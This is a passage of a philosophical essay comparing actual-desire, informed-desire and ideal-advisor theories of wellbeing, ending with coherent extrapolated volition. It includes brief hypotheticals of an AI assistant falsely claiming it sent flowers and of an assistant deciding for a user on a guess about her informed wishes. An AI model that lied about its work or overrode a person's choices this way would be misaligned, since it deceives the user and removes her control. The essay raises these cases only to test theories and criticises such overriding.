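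If the injections did appeal to the addict, Heathwood would accept that the drug benefits him. Heathwood says that a drug with no side effects and an endless supply would be more like a new food or hobby that someone comes to love, and that calling it an addiction biases our judgement. Many people will still feel that something is wrong. But this seems the most promising of the three proposals, because it explains why the original injections are worthless without also dismissing pain or the lives of people who never think about their lives as a whole. Its main drawback is practical, since people's choices don't reliably show what appeals to them.

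Parfit has a second argument for the global version, similar to the objection to hedonism about the long-lived oyster. He compares fifty years full of love and achievement with an endless life that contains a few small pleasures a day. If we add up fulfilled desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, although he would prefer the fifty years. Heathwood answers with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before, with each year about 95% as good. Each step multiplies the total by 1.9, and each seems worth taking, since a hundred years at 95% sounds better than fifty at full quality. But after 45 steps, each year is only about a tenth as good as in the first life. Someone who would take every step but still prefers the first life to the last has inconsistent global preferences, so those preferences don't settle which life is better.

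### Desires that change

Suppose a man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but comes to dread it as the day approaches. If his years of wanting to jump count toward his wellbeing, they might outweigh the dread, in which case his friends would do him good by making him jump. Richard Brandt, who had defended a desire theory in 1979, decided by 1982 that no version could handle such changes in desire satisfactorily, and gave the theory up.

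R.M. Hare proposed counting only desires about the time at which the person has them. The man's earlier wishes about his birthday then have no weight, and his friends should leave him on the ground. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) offers a similar solution, in which a desire is satisfied only if the person wants the thing and gets it at the same time. This also deals with what Henry Sidgwick called Dead Sea apples, things that disappoint us once we have them. If Mara lost all desire for the post in her first week, the 8 would hardly count, and her total abroad would be close to −15.

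Hare's rule has difficulty with regret. The man might stay on the ground and then wish every year that he had jumped. These wishes are about the past, so the rule ignores them, but they seem to be some reason to think that jumping would have been better for him. Heathwood suggests that a desire theorist might ignore desires about the future and count those about the present and the past. The theorist could instead ignore a past desire only if the person wanted it fulfilled on condition that he still had it. Most people's wishes about their own funerals are not conditional in this way, so they would still count.

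### Desires about distant things

Parfit wants a stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it. This case raises the question of whether a fulfilled desire must affect a person's life to make that person better off. Shelly Kagan's odder example is a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the simple theory implies that he is better off. Heathwood thought in 2005 that the simple theory was probably false because of cases like these, and he writes in his guide to Parfit that the problem still has no accepted solution.

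Parfit would count only desires about one's own life, whether or not one ever learns if they came true. In one of his examples, he is an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and never learns that his mistakes have ruined his children's lives. This is bad for him because he has failed at something he cared about. If an avalanche killed one of his children, that would not be bad for him in the same way, since his desire that the child live is not about his own life. The restriction also implies that a devoted football fan gains nothing when her team wins, which seems wrong.

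In 2006 Heathwood instead made wellbeing depend on whether a person believes that she is getting what she wants. The fan then benefits when she hears the score, and Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery. But a false belief counts as much as a true one. If Mara asked an assistant to send flowers to a friend, and it falsely told her that it had, she would gain as much as if it had sent them, so long as she never found out. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (Forrester 2023) avoids this by requiring awareness, which cannot be mistaken. The desire must be fulfilled, and the person must know both that it is fulfilled and that she has it. Mara would therefore gain nothing from the lie about the flowers.

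Requiring awareness for harms as well as benefits is harder to accept. Someone who strongly wants her husband to be faithful seems worse off if he has an affair, even if she never discovers it. Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life gives a more plausible answer than the awareness requirement in this case, but a less plausible one in the case of the football fan.

### The contented withdrawal

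On a theory that adds up desires, Mara's contented withdrawal makes her better off by 5, since her net fulfilment is 12 instead of 7. She has lost her friends, but the loss frustrates no desire because she no longer wants friends. A fulfilled desire can harm her only if it frustrates her other desires or if what she wanted was only a means to something else, and her evenings with the assistant increase her net fulfilment even after subtracting the desires they frustrate. This leaves aside whether she benefits at all from fulfilling a desire that the assistant helped to create.

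In a more extreme case that Heathwood discusses, a billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want. The offer includes a pill that will gradually make you want all of it. Far more of your desires would be fulfilled than in your present life, but few people would even consider accepting.

One could explain this by judging both lives by the desires you have now. But then the new life would be worse if you turned it down and better if you accepted it, since accepting would change your actual desires. People would also gain nothing by trying a cuisine they had no wish to try but would love. Heathwood therefore concludes that the new life would be better for you. He would refuse it himself and doesn't think this would be irrational, though he leaves open why not.

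He would presumably judge Mara's withdrawal the same way. He can add that we value more in a life than wellbeing. Two brothers are in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music and the other listening to Mozart on headphones. If their desires to hear their music are equally strong, Heathwood thinks they are equally well off, even if one has better taste. Mara's life may similarly be poorer in achievement without being worse for her. This position is consistent, but it is harder to accept about lost friendships than about Mozart, because most people want their children to have friends partly for the children's own good.

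The global version doesn't clearly give a different answer. Parfit's addict would prefer not to be an addict whether or not he took the drug, but Mara would object to her withdrawal only beforehand. Even then, she would object only if someone told her the facts. Until then, she may have no view about a life without friends because the possibility has not occurred to her, so there is no actual desire to count.

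### What the assistant would ask

An assistant guided by the actual-desire theory would first check whether Mara wants the thing for itself. If she doesn't, it would check whether the thing is likely to bring about what she does want. It would then try to predict what else she would want over the years if the wish were granted and if it weren't, and how much of that she would get in each case. It would give little weight to an old request she no longer cares about. It would not consider whether a desire is wise or worthwhile, and it would count her enjoyment only to the extent that she wants it.

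If Heathwood is right about appeal, the assistant would also need to know whether the idea of another evening's conversation appeals to Mara. Her usage records would show only that she keeps opening the app.

The hardest part would be estimating how strong Mara's desires are. Choices show which of two things a person prefers, but not by how much, and the summative formula requires those amounts. In the mistaken move, Mara's later desires might be fifteen small ones, each with a strength of 1. She would give up any one of them for the post, so an assistant that compared them with the post one at a time would always recommend the move, even though together they outweigh the post by nearly two to one.

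## Informed-desire theory: counting only what one would want with full information

Mara wanted the post abroad because she was wrong about what life there would be like. The actual-desire theory still counts her getting it as a gain of 8, which her later frustrations outweigh. Many philosophers think that a desire based on such a mistake should not count at all. The informed-desire theory counts only the desires a person has, or would have, with full factual information.

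### From Sidgwick to Brandt

In his *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered what "good" would mean if we explained it in terms of desire. He knew that people often lose interest in things once they have them, so the good would have to be what a person would want if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because someone can know that a job will be lonely without any sense of how the loneliness will feel.

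Sidgwick also required that the person think she could get the thing by her own efforts. Prudent people learn not to long for fine weather or great wealth, but they don't conclude that these things are any less good. As Heathwood points out, Sidgwick did not adopt this account of the good in the end, though it later inspired the political philosopher John Rawls.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. He held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, if they used all the relevant facts to consider what carrying out each plan would be like. This is close to the global version of the desire theory, with full information added.

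In 1979, Richard Brandt described a way to test a desire. The person would bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and as vividly as possible, a process Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process or arise from it.

### The orphan monk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of an orphan monk to explain why a desire theorist might require information. He has trained for the monastery since early childhood and led a sheltered life. He can remain a monk, or leave and become a cook or a gardener. Because he has no conception of the other two lives, he chooses to stay. The global version of the actual-desire theory implies that staying is best for him, since it is the whole life he most wants. But he might do much better as a gardener, and he might agree if he knew what gardening was like.

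The case is less of a problem for a summative theory, which adds up fulfilled desires. If the monk became a gardener, he would acquire new desires, and if enough of them were fulfilled, his total would be higher than in the monastery. A summative theorist can therefore say that he would be better off leaving, without asking what he would want if he were informed.

### Two readings of the theory

Brandt's definition covers desires that would survive full information and desires that it would produce. These lead to two different theories.

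On the first reading, the only desires that count are those a person actually has and would still have with full information. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theory must be read this way, because giving someone a thing she does not want satisfies no desire of hers. The entry classifies any theory on which it still benefits her as an objective-list theory that uses hypothetical desires to work out what is on the list.

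On the second reading, desires that a person would have if informed count even if she lacks them now. Heathwood describes such a theory, on which a person benefits from whatever she would want if she vividly grasped every non-evaluative fact. The theory leaves out evaluative facts because it is supposed to explain what makes a life good for someone. If her information included the fact that one life was better for her than another, something other than her desires would already have made it better.

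Suppose Mara asks an assistant for a free ticket to a play. If she knew how dull the play was, she would not want to see it and would instead want to go to a concert she has never thought about. Both readings imply that seeing the play does not benefit her. The second also implies that she misses a benefit by not going to the concert.

Fulfilling an uninformed wish harms a person only if she loses something that counts as a result, so a missed benefit is not in itself a harm. On the second reading, the play left her worse off if she would have gone to the concert had the assistant not found her the ticket, but not if she would otherwise have spent the evening on something equally worthless to her.

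In the mistaken move, Mara would not want the post if she had full information, so the 8 for that desire drops out of the calculation. If she would still have her later desires, which total 15, with full information, she ends up with −15 abroad and would have had +15 at home. Moving therefore leaves her worse off by 30, compared with 14 on the actual-desire theory.

On the second reading, the move also frustrates her informed desire to stay. But the theory should not count this desire separately if she would want to stay only for the sake of things she would later want at home, because the desire would not be intrinsic.

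### Caviar and pineapple

James Griffin's caviar example is a problem for the second reading. Griffin grants that he would want very different things if he fully appreciated everything he could have, and caviar might be one of them. But caviar is an acquired taste that he has not acquired, so giving it to him now would not benefit him unless it were part of some sensible training for his palate. The second reading implies that it would benefit him anyway, because he would want it if he were informed. Heathwood suspects that such a theory loses what made desire theories attractive, the idea that a person's good must appeal to that person.

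The first reading avoids this result, since Griffin has no actual desire for caviar. But it may seem too strict in a case from Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, where someone has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Eating some pineapple does seem good for him. A defender of the first reading can reply that he will want the pineapple as soon as he tastes it, and that this desire is both actual and well informed. Griffin's first taste of caviar would produce no such desire. (Peter Railton's solution is to ask what an informed Griffin would want for his uninformed self, which leads to the ideal-advisor theory.)

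### The grass-counter

Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. In the encyclopedia's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all about her other options and still wants above all to count the grass on the university's lawns. Because she actually has this desire and still has it with full information, both readings imply that counting grass is the best life for her, as long as it doesn't frustrate her other desires.

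Heathwood sees no clear reason why full information must always remove the desire to spend one's life counting blades of grass. The mathematician already knows that the number of blades is of no use to anyone, and she doesn't care. A theorist who insists that a properly informed person would lose this desire may be assuming that grass-counting is not worth wanting. That assumption requires a standard of what is worth wanting that does not come from desire.

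Rawls accepted that this life could be the man's good. Heathwood agrees, and explains our discomfort much as he did with the two brothers and their music, by saying that the life lacks excellence but not wellbeing. Stopping the man from counting would probably make him worse off. The encyclopedia treats the case as a point of basic disagreement.

### Why idealize?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles a desire theorist to bring in information. Sobel, who defends the informed-desire theory against him, explains Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. It makes sense to check your watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong.

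Improving a person's desires makes sense if they are a way of finding out what is good for her. But a desire theorist thinks her desires make things good for her, so it is unclear why they need improving.

The theorist could answer that informed desires give more plausible verdicts. Enoch thinks this is not enough, since one could invent many theories to fit the verdicts we already want. People also try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it, and Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are facts about value to discover. He is more lenient towards philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that these include many leading defenders of informed desires.

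Some desire theorists respond by dropping the requirement of information. Heathwood has already explained how the man with the allergy can be worse off for eating cherry pie that he actually wants. This explanation also has the advantage of not relying on a guess about what he would want if he knew about his allergy, since the man might know and still crave the pie. Eden Lin argued in 2019 that desire theorists can instead judge a thing by the attitudes a person has in the life where she gets it. This explains why pineapple would be good for someone who has never tried it, without appealing to an imaginary, better-informed person.

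Dropping the full-information requirement doesn't entirely avoid Enoch's challenge. He thinks anyone who counts only some actual desires also has to explain why the others don't count. This applies to Heathwood, who counts only desires for things a person finds appealing.

Sobel keeps the information requirement and defends it without assuming any independent facts about value. When someone wants a thing because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she wants the thing she imagines and not the thing itself. Informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order so that she reacts to what each flavour is really like, and they could do this without knowing or caring which flavour would win.

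Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But the defence still seems to explain well why Mara's desire for the post should not count, since the life she looked forward to was not available. It is a weaker argument for the second reading, because it gives a reason to ignore a desire for something that does not exist, but not obviously a reason to count a desire nobody has. Dale Dorsey argues instead that the central idea of such theories does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most of their defenders suppose.

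### The gift and the withdrawal

Mara already has full information when she makes the knowing gift, so her desire to help the stranger survives on both readings. If her later desires would survive too, the sums are the same as on the actual-desire theory, and she is worse off by 8. Following Rawls and asking which whole life she would choose gives the opposite result, because the informed Mara chooses the life in which she gives the money away. Barrett (2025) suggests that something is good for a person only when she desires it for her own sake. If Mara wants the treatment purely for the stranger's sake, her 10 does not count, and she is worse off by 28.

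In the contented withdrawal, the verdict depends on when she gets the information:

1. Before the first evening, Mara wants the assistant's company, and she also wants her friends. She does not know that the evenings will end her friendships.
2. Suppose she learns everything at this point. She objects to the withdrawal, so her desire for these evenings does not survive, but her desire for her friends does. The withdrawal then gives her something that does not count and takes away something that does. She is worse off.
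3. Suppose instead that she learns the same facts several years later. By then she does not want friends, and learning what she has lost does not make her want them again. Her desire for the evenings survives. Her net fulfilment is 12 instead of 7, so she is better off by 5.

The facts are the same both times, but she has different desires when she learns them. The requirement of full information therefore cannot tell us which verdict to accept. (The verdict in step 2 also assumes that her old desire for friends still counts after she has lost it, which R.M. Hare's rule about past desires would deny.)

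A fully informed teenager might be appalled by the quiet life she will love at forty, but her objection does not seem to show that the life is bad for her. So it seems wrong to require that the information always come before a person's desires change. But if it always came afterwards, any change that altered a person's desires thoroughly enough would count as a benefit.

A theorist could also judge each evening by what Mara would want that evening if she were informed. The early evenings would then be worthless to her and the later ones good for her, so the withdrawal would start to benefit her once she had stopped caring about what she had lost through it.

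Even so, the second reading has an advantage over the actual-desire theory here, because it can count an objection that Mara would have made if someone had told her what would happen. But to conclude that the withdrawal harms her, the theorist needs a further reason to trust the earlier Mara over the later one.

### Informing before acting

The theory suggests that an assistant should tell a person the facts that might change her mind before acting on an important wish, and then see what she wants. In the mistaken move, this could have kept Mara at home. The knowing gift would go ahead, because the giver already has the facts. In the contented withdrawal, there is a practical reason to give the person the facts at the start, when she can still keep her friends, even if the theory does not imply that her earlier answer is the right one.

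Informed-desire theory faces a difficulty because people can receive information without taking it in. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that presenting someone with the facts is not enough, since she may not understand them, and that even understanding them may not be enough. To choose well between two films, a person would need to know what effect each would have on her, and she could know that only if she had seen both. A full statement of the theory would therefore require her to have experienced every life open to her. *On the limits of idealized values* similarly lists access to all the relevant information separately from "vivid imaginative acquaintance" with the facts.

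No assistant can provide all of this. It might tell Mara that many newcomers to the city spend their first year alone. She could believe this and repeat it accurately to a friend while still picturing herself at dinner on a balcony full of people. She would still want the post after the briefing, but she might not after a month in the city, so she would learn more from a trial stay than from any document. A trial of the assistant's company would be less useful, because a month of pleasant evenings would not show her what several years of them would be like, and by the end she might already miss her friends less.

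## Ideal-advisor theory: what a fully informed self would want for the actual one

Full information would change a person, so what suits her once informed may not suit her as she is now. Peter Railton's solution, which philosophers call an ideal-advisor theory, treats the informed self as an advisor to the actual one. In *Facts and Values*, he wrote that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends.

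### Railton's formula

Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, gives the procedure in more detail:

1. Take an actual person, A, and imagine a version of her, A+, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ knows all the facts about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, along with the relevant laws of nature, and never errs in choosing means to ends.
2. Ask A+ what she would want A to want if she were to find herself in A's actual condition. What A+ wants for her own improved life does not matter.
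3. A+ will base her answer on certain facts about A. Because of these facts, A has what Railton calls an objective interest.
4. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse and upset his stomach. His informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. If Lonnie-Plus had to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want the clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie and the milk is not.

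According to Railton, the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make this true, and Lonnie-Plus wants what he wants because of them. This partly answers Enoch's question of why better-informed desires should matter, since the advisor picks out facts that hold anyway. But many facts about Lonnie, such as his shoe size, have nothing to do with his good. On Railton's theory, his dehydration differs from these only because an informed Lonnie would care about it.

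Ideal-advisor theory solves the problem of Griffin's caviar by asking what the informed self would want for the actual one. The informed Griffin knows that the actual Griffin has not acquired the taste, so he would not want his actual self to want caviar. Someone who has never tried pineapple gets different advice if his informed self knows that he would love it at the first bite. Shemmer gives the similar case of a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self's enjoyment has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

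The theory can also recognise goods that an informed person has no use for. In an example from Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, someone wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no desire to look it up, but would want her actual self to do so.

### Being wrong about one's own good

In Railton's short version, a person's good is more or less whatever he would have himself pursue "if he knew what he were doing". Lonnie is wrong about the milk by his own standard, not by a doctor's or a philosopher's view of how to live. If a fully informed Lonnie would still choose milk despite the bad stomach, then milk would be good for him.

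Railton also thinks that people would care about such advice. Someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little, or that she is giving one attractive feature too much weight. She would worry less if she learned that she would still want it with full information, and more if she learned that she wouldn't. Railton bases this claim on human psychology, and admits that she might keep wanting the thing even in the second case and that logic would not require her to stop.

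The theory is also meant to explain why some people do better than others. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids, and he recovers while Lonnie stays listless. After the milk makes him feel worse, Lonnie notices a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles over the day and feels much better the next morning. On later trips he looks for something similar, perhaps without knowing why it helps. Railton expects such trial and error to bring people's wants closer to their interests, though he thinks it is not unusual for people to live normal lives without ever noticing some of their most basic interests.

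Such learning works only if bad results feel bad. Mara might learn from a few unhappy months that her move abroad was a mistake, but she would get no similar warning about the contented withdrawal, because her pleasure increases.

In the example of the mistaken move, an informed Mara would want her actual self to stay at home, so getting the post leaves her worse off. Railton's theory doesn't measure how much worse off she is, because the advisor only ranks the options.

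### Can one advisor know every life?

An ideal advisor has to compare the lives that a person could lead. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could do this:

1. To say which life is best for a person, her advisor must be able to judge all the lives open to her.
2. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
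4. Therefore, no single advisor can judge all the lives.

As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, Sobel considers how an advisor might get the experience she needs. She could live the lives one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. If the orphan monk's advisor had already lived as a gardener, he would experience the monastery as a former gardener rather than as a man who had known nothing else.

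An advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel thinks this is the most plausible method, but that it also fails. Suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the advisor would judge it from a perspective she did not have at the time. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could would be too different from the actual person to advise her.

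Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, so an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati does not really show that such an advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine her leads to difficulties.

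Questioning premise 2 seems more promising. An advisor needs to know what a life is like, but she doesn't have to share the outlook of the person living it, and sometimes it is better if she doesn't. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea. His advisor should know how strong the craving would be without treating it as a reason to start. Premise 1 may also be too strong. A theory of wellbeing can allow that some very different lives cannot be ranked against each other, and an informed Mara does not need to judge every possible life to see that she should stay at home.

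Norlin suggests limiting the advisor to what the actual person is capable of knowing. Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, objected in 1995 to one such limit, the science of the person's own day, because it would make what is good for people depend implausibly on when they live. Smoking was bad for people in 1700, although no scientist then could have told them that it causes cancer. Reading "capable" more broadly, to include anything a human mind could take in, would avoid this problem.

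Loeb also argued that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that a person's judgements might keep changing as they learned more. An imaginary advisor has all the time she needs, but if her advice never settled, the theory would have no final answer to use.

### Why should the actual person listen?

Rosati has another argument, which applies even if a fully informed advisor is possible:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about.
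2. Full information could change what a person cares about so much that she might no longer be the same person.
3. The actual person may not care what this changed person wants for her.
4. Therefore, something is not good for her just because her advisor wants it for her.

Premise 1 is a form of the resonance constraint. Norlin illustrates the other premises with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with her friends to understand how much this bothers them. If she lacks this empathy herself, what an empathetic advisor wants may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to.

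Rosati herself is unsure how much the argument proves. As Shemmer reports, she does not think the advisor must be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advice can still have authority if it addresses the concerns that made someone look for a better-informed view, as when Lonnie wants to feel better and Lonnie-Plus can tell him how.

Rosati also objected that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Mara is impatient but wishes she were not, her advisor can take both into account.

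These replies are less convincing when information changes the advisor's basic aims. Shemmer imagines an advisor who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. It would seem unreasonable for the actual person to do so, even once she knew that her informed self wanted it.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a nearby music festival. Suppose an informed David would love music but the actual David feels nothing for it. Zhuang argues that the informed David's love of music then gives the actual David no reason to go. If the advice relied instead on a love of music that David already had, his good would depend on his present attitudes, which Railton wanted to avoid.

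Railton could answer that the advisor would consider how the actual David would react at the festival. If he would enjoy it, going seems good for him even though the idea does not appeal to him beforehand. If he would be bored, his advisor would not want him to go. This is a good answer for festivals, which a person can sample in an evening, but it does not help with the religious convert.

### What if the advisor has no goodwill?

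Sobel also worried that an advisor who had known near-perfect lives might think the actual person better off dead. Someone might similarly prefer death to living with severe brain damage because of how much she would have lost, not because the life would be bad in itself. Suppose Mara's balance of pleasure is 20 and her advisor has known lives with a balance of 1,000. Taking Mara's place would mean a drop of 980, which could seem unbearable to the advisor even though 20 is well above zero.

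Railton's advisor makes no errors in reasoning, so she could presumably recognise this bias and correct it. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that because this makes their choices inconsistent, any procedure for working out what they would consistently want has to remove the effect anyway.

But the advisor might not care about the actual person. Shemmer compares her to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The man wants this for his own sake, so we can't infer anything from it about what is good for the neighbour. If an advisor wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we should conclude that she had a perverse wish to see her actual self suffer.

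An advisor might also want things for moral reasons. In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) distinguishes the life that is best for a person from the morally best life. He observes that an altruistic and perfectly moral life could be hell for the person living it, with constant headaches, no achievements and an agonising early death. A conscientious advisor might still want her actual self to lead such a life.

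Requiring the advisor to be benevolent is the obvious remedy, but it makes the definition circular. As Shemmer explains, being benevolent toward someone means aiming at her wellbeing. The theory would then define a person's wellbeing as what her informed self would want for her if that self were aiming at her wellbeing, which may be true but doesn't tell us what wellbeing is.

Railton's best reply is that the advisor imagines being in the actual person's place. She would then have the ordinary concern people have for their own lives, so there would be no need to add benevolence to the theory. This deals with the advisor who prescribes hard work, because she would have to do the work herself.

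Ideal-advisor theory does not deal with altruism. In the knowing gift, Mara already knows all the relevant facts and wants to give her savings away. Her advisor would presumably want the same in her place, and Railton's formula then implies that the gift is good for her, even though she loses pleasure and her later desires are frustrated. Anyone who thinks that Mara makes a sacrifice has to tell the advisor to consider only Mara's own good, which brings back the circularity.

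Shemmer instead tries requiring that the advisor be able to justify her advice to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This would rule out the convert's advice without mentioning wellbeing. But Shemmer concludes that even the most coherent version of the theory falls short of what we ordinarily mean by wellbeing.

### Extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an extremely advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For a single person, the AI needs to work out only what she would want, since nobody else has to agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes three ways to extrapolate a person's wishes: giving her more true information, letting her consider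 more arguments, and increasing her self-knowledge, perhaps along with her self-control.

In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You guess that she would want lemonade if she knew this, so you bring her that. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky outlines how an AI might do the same for someone who is about to drink a glass of bleach that she takes for water:

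1. The AI builds a model that predicts her decisions. The model correctly predicts that she will drink the bleach.
2. The AI separates her beliefs, as the model represents them, from what she ultimately values.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, including the belief that the glass contains bleach.
4. It runs the model again. The model no longer predicts that she will drink from the glass, and the AI brings her water.

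Step 2 is difficult because people's values are messy. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no ranking fits her choices. An AI could still help her by offering all three at once, or by working out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. But bringing a vegetarian pepperoni because she would enjoy the taste most would not help her, so acting on extrapolated volition can conflict with hedonism.

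Extrapolated volition can also conflict with a person's wellbeing on almost any theory. Another of Arbital's examples is someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations. This change of mind might be admirable without being good for him. An AI that acts on extrapolated volition does whatever a person would want after thinking everything through, and she might want some of those things for the sake of strangers. In the knowing gift case, such an AI would give Mara's savings away.

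### A parliament of informed selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections also apply to the one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal. They first point out that an ideal-advisor theorist is defining what it is for something to be good for a person, so the definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI would use extrapolated volition only to find out what is good for that person, and a method of finding out can be useful without being perfect. A thermometer that is off by a tenth of a degree can still help someone decide whether to call a doctor, even though its readings could not define temperature.

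Their proposal is inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in a parliament, where they would vote on her choices and trade with one another. The parliament could combine the views of informed selves who disagree, such as a woman's informed selves at thirty and at sixty. This addresses Sobel's objection that an ideal-advisor theory gives each person too many such voices. It also avoids the problems with amnesia, since no member has to live several lives in turn.

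Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the members might still think the actual person better off dead. The members may also misjudge lives they don't know, since none of them has lived every life. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". Accurate simulations might also have moral claims of their own.

### Which way of becoming informed?

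The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of her would value. He argues that different ways of idealizing her would give different answers, and that only her own choice selects one of them. The view covers more than wellbeing, but most of his argument also applies to Railton's theory.

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her informed self has read it, that self will regard it as a revelation, while the actual woman may regard it as brainwashing. A person's final values might also depend on the order in which she reads books or has experiences, even if she eventually gets through all of them.

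A person with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something the actual Carlsmith cannot understand. The actual Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies, and his informed self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

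As with Enoch's watch, if the procedure is what makes things valuable, no independent fact can show which procedure to trust. Carlsmith considers letting a person's own attitudes select it. But the person's present attitudes may be mistaken or conflict, and her idealized attitudes depend on which procedure idealized her. Using her idealized attitudes would be like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self.

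Different procedures may still produce much of the same advice. Carlsmith says that none of his remotely plausible informed selves would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him. Lonnie's informed selves would probably all advise against the milk. But where informed selves disagree, Carlsmith's argument is a serious problem for Railton. Much of the theory's appeal was that a person could be wrong about her own good, which is much harder to explain if she also chooses whose advice counts.

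### Two informed Maras

In the case of contented withdrawal, two informed versions of Mara give her actual self different advice, though neither is mistaken about the facts. The one from before the first evening advises her to keep her friends, and the one from several years later advises her to carry on as she is.

Railton's formula refers to a person's present situation, so perhaps each informed Mara is right about her own time. This fits Railton's claim that facts about the person make the advice correct, since Mara's tastes are among those facts and have changed. But whether the withdrawal leaves her worse off is a question about the whole period. If the two informed Maras could talk, one might persuade the other, though the result might depend on who spoke first.

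A parliament would produce an answer, but it would depend on who had a seat. Suppose the AI follows Mara along the path on which she withdraws, takes one informed Mara from each of forty years, and finds that she stops wanting friends after two. The vote is 38 to 2 in favour of the evenings. If the AI also seats forty informed Maras from the path on which she keeps her friends, and they all object to losing them, the vote is 42 to 38 against the evenings. Trading votes could change the result again if some members cared about the issue much more than others.

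Muehlhauser and Williamson can accept a method that is sometimes inaccurate. But to say which of these votes was inaccurate, we would already have to know which Mara was right. An objective-list theorist could side with the earlier Mara on the grounds that friendship is good for people. Railton's theory does not allow this, because on his view friendship is good for Mara only if her informed self would want it for her.

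### Could an assistant be the advisor?

An assistant could do part of an ideal advisor's job. Railton expects people to agree most about what is good for them where they are most alike, so an assistant that knew the standard treatment for dehydration could correct Lonnie without knowing much else about him. But Railton also expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties ordinarily do. Whether Mara would be happy abroad depends on her particular tastes, and the assistant can't consult a fully informed Mara. It would have only what she has told it and what it has seen her do to predict how she would react to a life she has never led.

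Arbital does not recommend coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for the first very advanced AI, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is hard to make precise. For small requests, acting on a guess about what an informed person would want is mostly harmless, since a friend who dislikes lemonade can send it back. A decision about moving abroad is much harder to reverse. An assistant that acted on such a guess would be taking that decision away from Mara on the authority of a hypothetical, better-informed version of her.

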